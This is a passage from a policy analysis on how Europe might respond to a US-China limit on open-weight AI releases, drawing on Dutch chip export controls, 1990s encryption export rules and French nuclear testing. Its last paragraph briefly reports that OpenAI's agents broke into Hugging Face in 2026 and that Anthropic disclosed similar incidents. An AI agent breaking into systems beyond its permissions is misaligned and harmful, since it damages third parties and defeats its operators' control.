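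Jasmin Ehbauer and Joris Leander Kanowski criticized the strategy in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), from the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German non-profit group that campaigns for digital rights. They pointed out that the first part of the strategy is "sovereign" access to the world's best models, which in practice means continuing to rely on American suppliers, and that European models come second, as a fallback. They found little new money in the plan and almost nothing on the AI Act. They also questioned the call for more speed, asking in which direction Germany was supposed to accelerate and whether society should set a framework first.

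This order of priorities could influence Germany's response to a limit. Washington could make access to American models depend on a government's cooperation, so a government that relies on those models would risk losing them if it refused. That threat would matter less if the government also had strong European models to use instead.

Not all of Europe's plans run through Mistral or Berlin. Lescure said in San Francisco that if European AI came down to Mistral alone, "we are lost". In June the Commission had chosen a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model on the EU's public supercomputers. It should have more than 400 billion parameters and work in all 24 official EU languages. If every parameter is active for every token, the Commission's formula puts the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at

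D ≈ 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12 tokens.

That is less than a third of the text used to train the first Apertus, so a dense model of this size would almost certainly exceed the threshold. A mixture-of-experts design would need more text to reach it. If the project succeeds, the EU will have paid for the kind of open model that a compute-based limit would cover, and forbidding its publication would be awkward.

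### The Dublin meeting

The 27 EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Mensch on competitiveness and from Hinton on AI's effects on society and security. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), a preparatory note listed Europe's dependence on outside suppliers for computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software. The note also stated that investors from outside the EU often pay for large, risky projects that European investors can't yet finance. Mistral's September funding round, led by Samsung, is an example.

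The meeting's results were mostly about money. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed to invest at least €500 billion in technological sovereignty and promised a financing proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Most of that sum was still unsecured, according to a Le Monde report relayed by Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026). The EU's plan to build seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, for around €30 billion had stalled in a dispute between member states over the 2028–2034 budget. After the meeting, President Macron announced that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December to strengthen cooperation, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks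 team* (2026).

On safety, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, called for clear supervision and international cooperation. He argued that the EU's experience with the AI Act equipped it to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The United States and China belong to the G20 and the United Nations, but they were conducting their own dialogue elsewhere. None of the accounts of the Dublin meeting mentions a common position on slowing development, on open weights or on what the EU would do if the two countries agreed on a limit.

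The meeting was not meant to produce immediate decisions. The leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium, and a summit later that year will focus mainly on AI's social effects. If Trump and Xi announced a release limit at the G20 in mid-December, the EU's leaders would have no agreed response, and their next scheduled discussion of AI would be seven weeks away.

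## Dutch and EU alignment with American chip export controls

The Netherlands is the clearest recent example of a European government adopting a technology limit designed elsewhere. Since 2019 it has kept ASML, a shareholder in Mistral, from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Since 2023 it has extended the restrictions to older machines, each extension within a year of a similar American rule. By December 2026 the Dutch government was lobbying against an American bill that would force it to go further.

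### Two kinds of lithography machine

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Chipmakers repeat the step for dozens of layers. The finest lines that a machine can print in one exposure depend on its light and its optics:

smallest feature ≈ k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's process and is around 0.3 in advanced production.

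ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. They can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33 and can print features of about 12 nanometres.

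A chipmaker without EUV machines can expose the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, though this is slower and spoils more chips. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used immersion machines to make Huawei phone processors only a few generations behind the best. Withholding EUV machines therefore slows China without stopping it, which is why Washington turned its attention to immersion machines too.

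ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and Japan's Nikon is its only rival in immersion lithography machines. Because ASML exports from the Netherlands, the Dutch government can close most of the world market to a Chinese buyer.

### From a lapsed licence to three Dutch rules

The first restriction relied on existing law. EUV machines already needed an export licence, and the Dutch government had granted one for a machine ordered by a Chinese customer. It let the licence expire in 2019 without renewing it. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan American commentary, the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. ASML has never shipped an EUV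 machine to China.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to China, and American manufacturers complained that foreign rivals could take over those sales. Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that new controls were coming, without naming China or ASML.

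The Dutch government published its rule on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It required a licence to export ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and some other equipment. ASML kept shipping under existing licences for the rest of the year, although the government partly revoked one of them shortly before it expired.

In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls to two older machines made by the Dutch company ASML, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese chip factories. ASML then needed a licence from the US Department of Commerce to ship them there from Veldhoven. In September 2024 the Dutch government responded by requiring its own licences for both models. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* described this as aligning with the American restrictions. ASML told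 its shareholders that licensing for the two machines would move from the American to the Dutch government.

A further Dutch rule, in force since 1 April 2025, extended export controls to certain measuring and inspection equipment, which chipmakers use to find faults during production. It came four months after an American package on similar tools. The two earlier Dutch rules each came about 11 months after their American counterparts.

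In September 2024, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that it was getting "harder and harder" to justify the export restrictions on national security grounds and that the motives for them had become more economic.

### Who can require a licence in the EU

The EU's common list of dual-use items is Annex I of Regulation 2021/821. Most entries come from international regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries, including Russia, agree on lists by consensus. The authority of the country where the exporter is established decides on each licence application, so ASML cannot apply in Germany if the Netherlands refuses.

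Article 9 allows member states to control items outside Annex I. A government that adopts such controls must notify the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission publishes the national lists. The Dutch rules on immersion machines use this power. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, states that the Netherlands cannot control items that Wassenaar does not cover, but the 2023 Dutch rule controls such items.

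Article 10 lets a member state require export licences for items on another member state's national list. If a German company wanted to export a machine that appears only on the Dutch list, the German authority could require a licence by informing the company that the machine might be used for a purpose that threatens public security. Germany would not need its own list, but it would have to act case by case and would not be obliged to act. A member state that put model weights on its list could give other member states the same option, if the regulation covers weights that a developer publishes for free, which is a separate legal question.

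### How American rules reach Dutch machines

The United States applies its export controls to foreign-made products through two main rules. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under American control if controlled American content makes up more than a certain share of its value. The usual threshold for China is 25 per cent, but Washington cut it to zero for certain lithography machines in October 2023, which brought the two older ASML models under American control. The foreign direct product rule covers even goods with no American parts if they were made with American software or technology, or in a factory built on them.

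ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego, and its products contain American components and software, so the United States could have controlled more of its sales directly. Instead, it rewarded countries that aligned their controls with its own. When it applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted machines exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

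The United States has also tried this method on AI models. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including some trained abroad on advanced American chips. It exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The rule is still a precedent for claiming jurisdiction over a European model because of the chips used to train it, and Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Kyutai all train on Nvidia chips.

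### What ASML sold to China under the controls

The restrictions did not reduce ASML's sales in China. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the company's annual reports. The 2025 share and the 2026 forecast come from *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), and the euro amounts for those two years are derived from ASML's total sales and its October forecast.

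| Year | Share of ASML's net sales from China | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 per cent | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 26 per cent | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 36 per cent | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 29 per cent | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | 20 per cent | €9 billion |

ASML's sales to China rose to three and a half times their 2022 level in the two years when the Dutch government introduced its first rules. Chinese chipmakers bought the older DUV machines that remained legal, partly because they expected the rules to tighten. China's share of ASML's sales has fallen since 2024 as sales elsewhere have grown quickly, but forecast sales to China for 2026 are only slightly below the 2025 amount in euros. Other published figures for China's share in 2025 differ. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 per cent, which seems to cover machines but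 not servicing, and CSIS gives 27 per cent.

The cost of alignment is the difference between these sales and what ASML would have sold without controls, which nobody can observe. ASML could probably have sold EUV machines to China for well over €100 million each. The gaps in the controls that let the older business grow also made the controls less effective. According to IO+, the Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

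### The Commission's search for a common list

The Commission had no part in the January 2023 understanding, which concerned a licensing power that belongs to member states. The Commission later worried that the 27 governments would draw up different control lists and that the United States would press them one at a time. In a January 2024 white paper, it proposed more political coordination and a way to adopt common controls when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could not agree. Agreement there had become much harder since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine.

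In September 2025, the Commission updated Annex I to include items on which Wassenaar members had failed to reach consensus, including some chipmaking equipment and advanced processors. The EU can therefore add a new technology to its common list without Russia's agreement. However, this method depends on broad support among the member states, and each of them still decides on its own exporters' licences. CSIS notes that the EU has no equivalent of the American export control bureau that could enforce a common policy.

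### Chinese countermeasures and the Nexperia dispute

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers and defence companies use. It did not present the step as a reply to the Dutch, and the United States was probably the main target. In 2025 China added several rare earths, which European manufacturers need for magnets in cars and wind turbines. CSIS reports that in April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into a single framework for supply-chain security.

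The Netherlands came under pressure from both the United States and China in the dispute over Nexperia, a Nijmegen chip company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that every car contains in large numbers. Washington put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one, which exposed Nexperia to the same restrictions.

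The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He cited serious failings in its management and a risk that its technology and production would leave Europe. The government denied acting on American instructions, but Dutch court documents showed that American officials had said in June that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the restrictions. CSIS concludes that American pressure led "in part" to the intervention.

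China replied on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers began to run short within weeks, and Honda had to stop work at plants in Mexico. A trade truce between Trump and Xi at the end of October led the United States to suspend its ownership rule for a year and China to begin allowing exports again. Karremans then suspended his order on 19 November.

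The United States and China had created much of the problem and settled most of it without involving the Dutch. Nexperia's Dutch head office and its Chinese factory remained in conflict afterwards. The episode made European governments warier of following American restrictions on China, since China can punish a small country with little harm to itself.

### The American bill of 2026

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to stop Chinese companies from buying from foreign suppliers the products that American suppliers may not sell them. The act would turn the practice of the previous years into an ultimatum to allies. According to Zhang, the Senate's version gives them 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days.

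The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give American agencies 240 days to identify the equipment on which Chinese chipmakers depend and ask the countries that supply it for controls with "the same practical effect" as American ones. If a country had not adopted them by then, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's exports. It could do so directly, because the bill covers any foreign machine with any controlled American content. It could also restrict what foreign companies may do with essential American components. The department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, for an ally already taking verifiable steps, but it could not accept weaker rules. The department could lift the American controls once a country had complied.

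The Dutch government prefers to judge export licence applications case by case. A presumption of refusal for whole categories of Chinese factories would leave its officials little to decide, even if they remained formally responsible for licensing.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a complete ban on servicing machines in China would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, IO+ reported. That would be nearly €5 billion, based on 2025 sales. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, and IO+ estimates that the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without it. Fouquet has argued that going too far would speed up China's development of rival machines. ASML has a commercial interest in that argument, but the think tank CSIS also makes it.

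#### Dutch and European resistance

Dutch ministers visited Washington twice by June to object to the bill, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten said in September that he was confident of a compromise. The tone hardened in November. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to prevent the bill from passing. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as telling parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." If Congress adopted the bill anyway, he would ask the administration not to enforce it.

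Other governments backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media report relaying Politico, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden among them. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) reports that he also said the EU shared the American aim of keeping advanced technology from being misused and that its existing controls had no leaks.

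On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had softened one provision so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so. Sjoerdsma rejected the compromise on 4 December, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. The defence bill still needed final votes and the president's signature.

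Jetten's cabinet also wrote to Congress. Jetten called it a fundamentally wrong principle for Washington to be able to intervene in foreign companies, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. American chipmakers cannot produce advanced chips without ASML's machines. When journalists asked whether he would use that as leverage, he declined to say but ruled nothing out. He plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit.

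If the bill passes, the EU has legal means of resisting it, but they have not worked well in the past. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws that apply abroad. In 2018 the EU extended it to American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing the American market. ASML, which has a factory in San Diego and large American customers, would face a similar choice.

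The Dutch accepted the earlier controls after private negotiation, and their sales to China grew. They oppose a bill that would impose controls by deadline and cost ASML billions. Because the bill differs from the earlier controls in both procedure and financial cost, it is hard to tell how much of the resistance is about principle and how much is about money.

### Where the comparison with model weights breaks down

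Every Dutch concession to Washington on chip exports risked retaliation from Beijing, which gave the Dutch government a reason to move slowly and keep its measures narrow. If the United States and China agreed to limit open-weight releases, Beijing would no longer punish Europe for complying and might instead punish it for refusing. A European government that defied the limit could then face pressure over American chips and Chinese minerals at the same time, and neither power would have an interest in protecting it from the other.

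The Netherlands also took part in the January 2023 talks and could shape what it agreed to. Europe would have no such role in a bargain between Trump and Xi. The MATCH Act dispute suggests that governments would object to how the limit was made, even if they agreed with its purpose.

The United States could press the Dutch effectively because it knew exactly what it wanted to stop. Only one company, ASML, makes EUV machines. Each weighs about as much as a large aircraft, arrives in many crates and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. If the Dutch had allowed ASML to export one to China in 2019, China would have had one machine, and ASML could still have refused to maintain it. A developer has no similar control over weights once they are published. A government that adopted a release limit 11 months late, as the Dutch did with their first two rules, would therefore be too late to stop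 any model published in the meantime.

The United States has leverage over European developers, but it works more slowly. It could refuse new chips to a company or country that ignored a limit, which would hurt Mistral's next model more than its current one. Once a model had been trained on chips in a European data centre, the United States could only threaten penalties. The Commerce Department could make that threat in advance, as the bill's sponsors propose it do to ASML by letter, and a company with American investors would have to take it seriously.

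The Dutch case also suggests that governments accept a limit more readily when it doesn't affect most of their exports. The EUV ban covered a product that China had barely begun to buy, while older machines continued to sell in record numbers. A limit on open-weight releases would be similarly attractive if its threshold were well above current European models, because Mistral could keep publishing every model it could build.

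## Encryption software in the 1990s and French nuclear testing

The Dutch government helped shape the chip controls it first adopted. In two older cases, Europeans did not follow limits that larger powers had set. During the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but programmers and companies in Europe supplied it. France refused to join the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had negotiated, and continued atmospheric testing until 1974.

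### The American limit on key length

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys one by one. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The table shows how long a computer that tests a billion keys a second would need to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
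|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

A thousand such computers could try every 56-bit key in 20 hours, but 128-bit keys would still be out of reach. An intelligence agency therefore had good reason to care about the limit on key length.

Until late 1996 the United States kept encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits on its munitions list, so exporters needed a State Department licence, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for "key recovery", a built-in way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home.

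Most European countries had looser export rules than the United States. In 1991 COCOM, the Western bloc's export control body, decided to let its members freely export mass-market and public-domain encryption software. Most members adopted this change, while the United States kept its own regulations, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005).

### Strong software from Europe

Tatu Ylönen, a researcher at the Helsinki University of Technology, wrote the program SSH in 1995 after an attacker collected passwords from the university's network. SSH encrypts the connection when someone logs in to a remote computer. Ylönen released it online with its source code in July, and by December about 20,000 people in 50 countries were using it, according to the computing publisher O'Reilly.

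The encryption program SSH normally used keys of 128 or 168 bits. Ylönen (1996) argued in *SSH* that strong encryption cost no more than weak encryption, and that weak encryption would only leave data open to criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. He advised people outside the United States not to download the program from American servers, because the US government might treat sending it back out of the country as a crime. The ciphers were already public, and one came from Switzerland; Ylönen contributed a program that an ordinary system administrator could install.

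Ylönen could not take back the code he had already released either. He put later versions under tighter licences, but in 1999 volunteer developers built OpenSSH from version 1.2.12, the last one they considered free enough, according to the OpenSSH project's history.

The American program PGP, which Phil Zimmermann wrote to encrypt email, reached Europe partly through a book of its source code that MIT Press published in 1995. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, described how he rebuilt the program at the University of Bremen by scanning the pages. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but he noticed that international booksellers ignored the warning.

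Two years later, activists including Ståle Schumacher did the same with PGP 5.0, whose code filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. They took the books to Norway and scanned the pages back into text. The legal argument was that the United States did not ban the export of printed source code, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. The scanned code appeared on a University of Oslo website in August 1997. Someone had already posted the code on a Dutch site without claiming that its export was legal, according to Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997). The scanning therefore did little to make PGP more available, but it gave cautious users a copy with a stronger claim to legal export.

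Companies also used the gap between American and European rules. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong ciphers. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey, but the count doesn't depend on opinions about the policy.

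The most telling example is Brokat, a German company that began by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American limit on encryption exports was also costing American companies many sales of other products.

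#### German money for GnuPG

European governments mostly tolerated this trade, and in 1999 Germany paid for some of it. In 1997 Germany's interior minister, Manfred Kanther, had wanted to allow only encryption whose makers would give keys to the police, while the economics minister opposed any restriction. In June 1999 a new government announced that it would leave encryption freely available and support its spread.

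That November the economics ministry granted 318,000 marks, about $170,000 (Wayner, *Germany Awards Grant for Encryption*, 1999), for work on GnuPG, a free alternative to PGP by the German developer Werner Koch. The recipients complained that American export rules made PGP unsuitable for many uses abroad and that its current versions supported third-party access to keys, according to the German Unix User Group's *A project to improve and commercialize GnuPG, the GNU Privacy Guard* (1999). *A Decade of GnuPG* describes the grant as a public demonstration of the government's policy. Koch recalled in *GnuPG and g10code* (2014) that the money, meant for a Windows version, also helped pay for maintenance.

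It was a small sum, and the risk was small too. Washington had announced two months earlier that it would relax its own controls.

### The 1998 Wassenaar compromise

In 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement kept the exemption for mass-market and public-domain software that its predecessor, COCOM, had made. The United States, France, Russia, Australia and New Zealand controlled such software anyway. In December 1998 the members agreed in Vienna to exempt mass-market products only up to 64 bits. This loosened the rules for American companies but tightened them for German ones, which had been free to export mass-market software of any strength. Taylor (1998), in *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries*, reported that officials said the restriction served public safety and that they would review it after two years.

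The members kept the exemption for software "in the public domain" unchanged. They defined this as software available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright alone did not disqualify a program. Under that definition, a company selling a 128-bit program in shops needed an export licence, but a volunteer giving away an equally strong one did not.

The GNU Project, which promotes free software, at first feared the opposite. After reading a newspaper article, it appealed for volunteers in countries outside the arrangement to take over encryption work. It withdrew the alarm once the text appeared but kept its preparations in place because the United States still wanted tighter rules, according to the GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement*.

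The arrangement has no legal force until each member writes it into national law, and members applied it differently. Finnish officials promised that nothing would change for public-domain software. Australia reportedly removed the exemption from its own list, and the GNU Project heard that a Danish ministry had told an administrator to stop offering PGP for download. The members also left it unclear whether putting software on the internet counted as an export.

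They dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products in December 2000, and the EU followed in March 2001.

#### The American relaxation of 2000

By then the United States had lifted most of its limits on encryption exports. From 14 January 2000, American companies could export encryption of any strength to private users everywhere except seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, usually after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was an ordinary retail one. Developers of open-source encryption could publish their code without review if they emailed its internet address to the Commerce Department by the time they posted it. China's commerce ministry now promises a similar arrangement for open-source models, with approval granted on filing.

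European competition was one reason for the change. American companies feared that the EU would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. In *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration promised to ensure that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if it did. The controls also faced opposition inside the United States, where a court had ruled that source code was protected speech, so it is hard to say how much the Europeans contributed. The Europeans held out until the United States abandoned the limit it had set.

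### French controls on encryption at home

France was an exception in Europe because it restricted the encryption its own residents could use. A law of December 1990 required government permission for any use of encryption, according to Praxagora (1998). Under a 1996 law, people could use strong encryption freely if they left their keys with an approved agency that would hand them to the authorities on request. The only agency ever approved was the government office that also handled applications for permission. Koops heard that people widely ignored the rules, but found that individuals and companies seemed unable to get permission for strong encryption.

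On 19 January 1999, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin raised the limit on freely usable encryption from 40 to 128 bits and announced that people would no longer have to deposit their keys. *France Allows 128 Bit Crypto* (Young, 1999) reports that he justified the change by the growth of electronic espionage, which made encryption essential for protecting private communication. The government had come to consider the threat of foreign spying more important than the convenience of the French police and intelligence services. In 2004, France's law on the digital economy removed the remaining limits on using encryption.

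The United States had not imposed the French limit, which was stricter than any that Americans faced at home. A European government might likewise restrict model weights for its own security reasons, regardless of what the United States and China agreed.

### France and the 1963 test ban

On 25 July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators in Moscow initialled a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to Realtime1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban*, they left out underground tests because the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not accept the on-site inspections the West wanted to check suspicious tremors.

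France had exploded its first atomic bomb in Algeria in 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, which the other three already had. To win France over, President Kennedy wrote to President Charles de Gaulle hinting at American nuclear assistance, and decided to keep the wording vague, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. He also wanted his negotiator to urge the Russians not to comment if France refused.

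De Gaulle refused at a press conference on 29 July. He said the treaty would neither remove the danger of nuclear war nor slow the arms race, which only disarmament could do. France would not be "diverted from equipping herself with the means of immeasurable destruction" that others had, because without them it would lose its security and independence. He also complained that the Anglo-Saxons and the Soviets were negotiating a separate non-aggression pact without the Europeans, and said France would not accept an arrangement made "above her head" (Time's *Cold War*). He later mocked the many countries that had signed, saying they had no means of testing, so it was like asking people not to swim across the Channel (Time's *France*).

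France moved its nuclear testing to Polynesia and carried out more than 40 atmospheric tests there between 1966 and 1974, including the test of its first hydrogen bomb in 1968. It could defy the ban because it had its own scientists, materials and remote territory, and because de Gaulle was willing to do without American help.

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout from its nuclear tests. The court asked France to avoid tests that spread fallout while it considered the case, but France rejected its jurisdiction and continued. In 1974 the French government announced that it would test only underground, though it never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The court then ended the case, ruling that France had bound itself by its public statements. Foreign pressure contributed to the change, but by this time French engineers could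 also continue their work in shafts drilled under the atolls.

### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the full test ban

France also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though it said it would behave as if it had signed. President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991, as part of a disarmament plan, that France would join, and it did so in August 1992. It could keep its arsenal because the treaty recognises any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state.

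Mitterrand suspended underground tests in 1992. His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series in 1995. He said the tests would confirm that French warheads were safe and reliable and provide the data to simulate explosions on computers afterwards. The decision set off protests and boycotts of French goods around the world.

That August the French ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, Gérard Errera, accepted a treaty that would ban every nuclear explosion, however small. Britain, Russia and the American military still wanted to allow low-yield tests, according to The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*. Greenpeace suspected that France was keeping an escape clause. France carried out six tests, ending in January 1996, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature that September.

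France refused to accept a ban on nuclear testing while it still needed the tests, then accepted a stricter ban once it no longer needed them. A European AI developer that is behind its rivals could have the same incentive to reject limits until it catches up.

### Where model weights differ

A single researcher could write SSH, and Germany's contribution to GnuPG would barely have paid for a few engineers, while the French bomb took a wealthy state years of work. Training a large model takes resources somewhere between the two. Very few European organisations could match the computing power behind Mistral Large 4, so a government trying to stop such releases would have to deal with only a handful of developers, compared with thousands of programmers in the 1990s. Those programmers could write a cipher from a published description, but nobody can recreate a model's weights from a description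 of the model. If American and Chinese companies withheld their best weights, Europeans would have to train their own models or imitate the withheld ones through distillation.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them as easily as they could copy SSH. A French nuclear test did not give any other country a bomb, and the 1963 treaty reduced fallout even though France and China kept testing, because every explosion that other countries avoided helped. A limit on releasing weights cannot partly succeed in this way, because a single publication can defeat it.

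Printing model weights in books would not work, however. Even the compressed version of Large 4 is about 610 gigabytes. At two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, it would fill about 400 million pages.

A limit on releasing weights would also be easier to verify than a limit on training. Other countries could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from far away but had more trouble identifying underground ones, and the 1963 negotiators banned only the kinds of test they could check. Published weights are even easier to detect, because developers post them for anyone to download. Training a model in secret, or passing its weights to a friendly government, is much harder to see. Washington and Beijing might therefore find it easier to agree on limits to publication than on limits to training.

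The two cases differ most in who was harmed. Strong encryption mainly protected its users, and the main losers were police and intelligence agencies that could no longer read users' messages. That made it fairly easy for Germany to subsidise GnuPG and for Jospin to change course. Fallout from France's nuclear tests landed on other people, and its Pacific neighbours took France to court. A model that is good at finding software flaws would help defenders, as encryption did, but it could also help someone shut down a hospital in another country. European governments would find it much harder to defend a release once it had caused such harm abroad. Societies coped with strong encryption despite the warnings, but that is weak evidence that they would cope with a model able to help make biological weapons.

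## Whether restricted open-weight models could be released from Europe

In the 1990s, encryption software that Americans could not lawfully export still reached the public from servers in Europe. If the United States and China agreed to limit the weights their own laboratories publish, Europe could again become a place from which people can lawfully publish what is restricted elsewhere. A restricted laboratory might move its legal seat to Europe or publish through a European subsidiary. A European company might retrain weights that are already public, or somebody might repost a leaked or older copy.

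No company has announced a plan to release restricted open-weight models from Europe, and no lawyer or official appears to have published an analysis of one. How the law would treat each route must therefore be inferred largely from its text.

### What the Commission could do, and how soon

Duties under the AI Act depend on where a model is available, so a developer's duties change little if it moves to Europe. According to the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market can be its provider, wherever they are based. A Californian laboratory that offers weights for download in the EU already has nearly the same duties as one in Paris.

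The Commission's powers come in a rough order. It asks for information first and can then evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before an evaluation. *Article 93* covers the measures that can follow. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce risks only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. A separate point, which lacks that condition, lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the request is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it need not finish an evaluation before asking a provider to hold a model back.

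The European Commission has moved slowly so far. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon that it had sent both companies specific questions on 6 November and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Formal investigations might open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. That would be five or six months after the first break-in, which the whole industry knew about.

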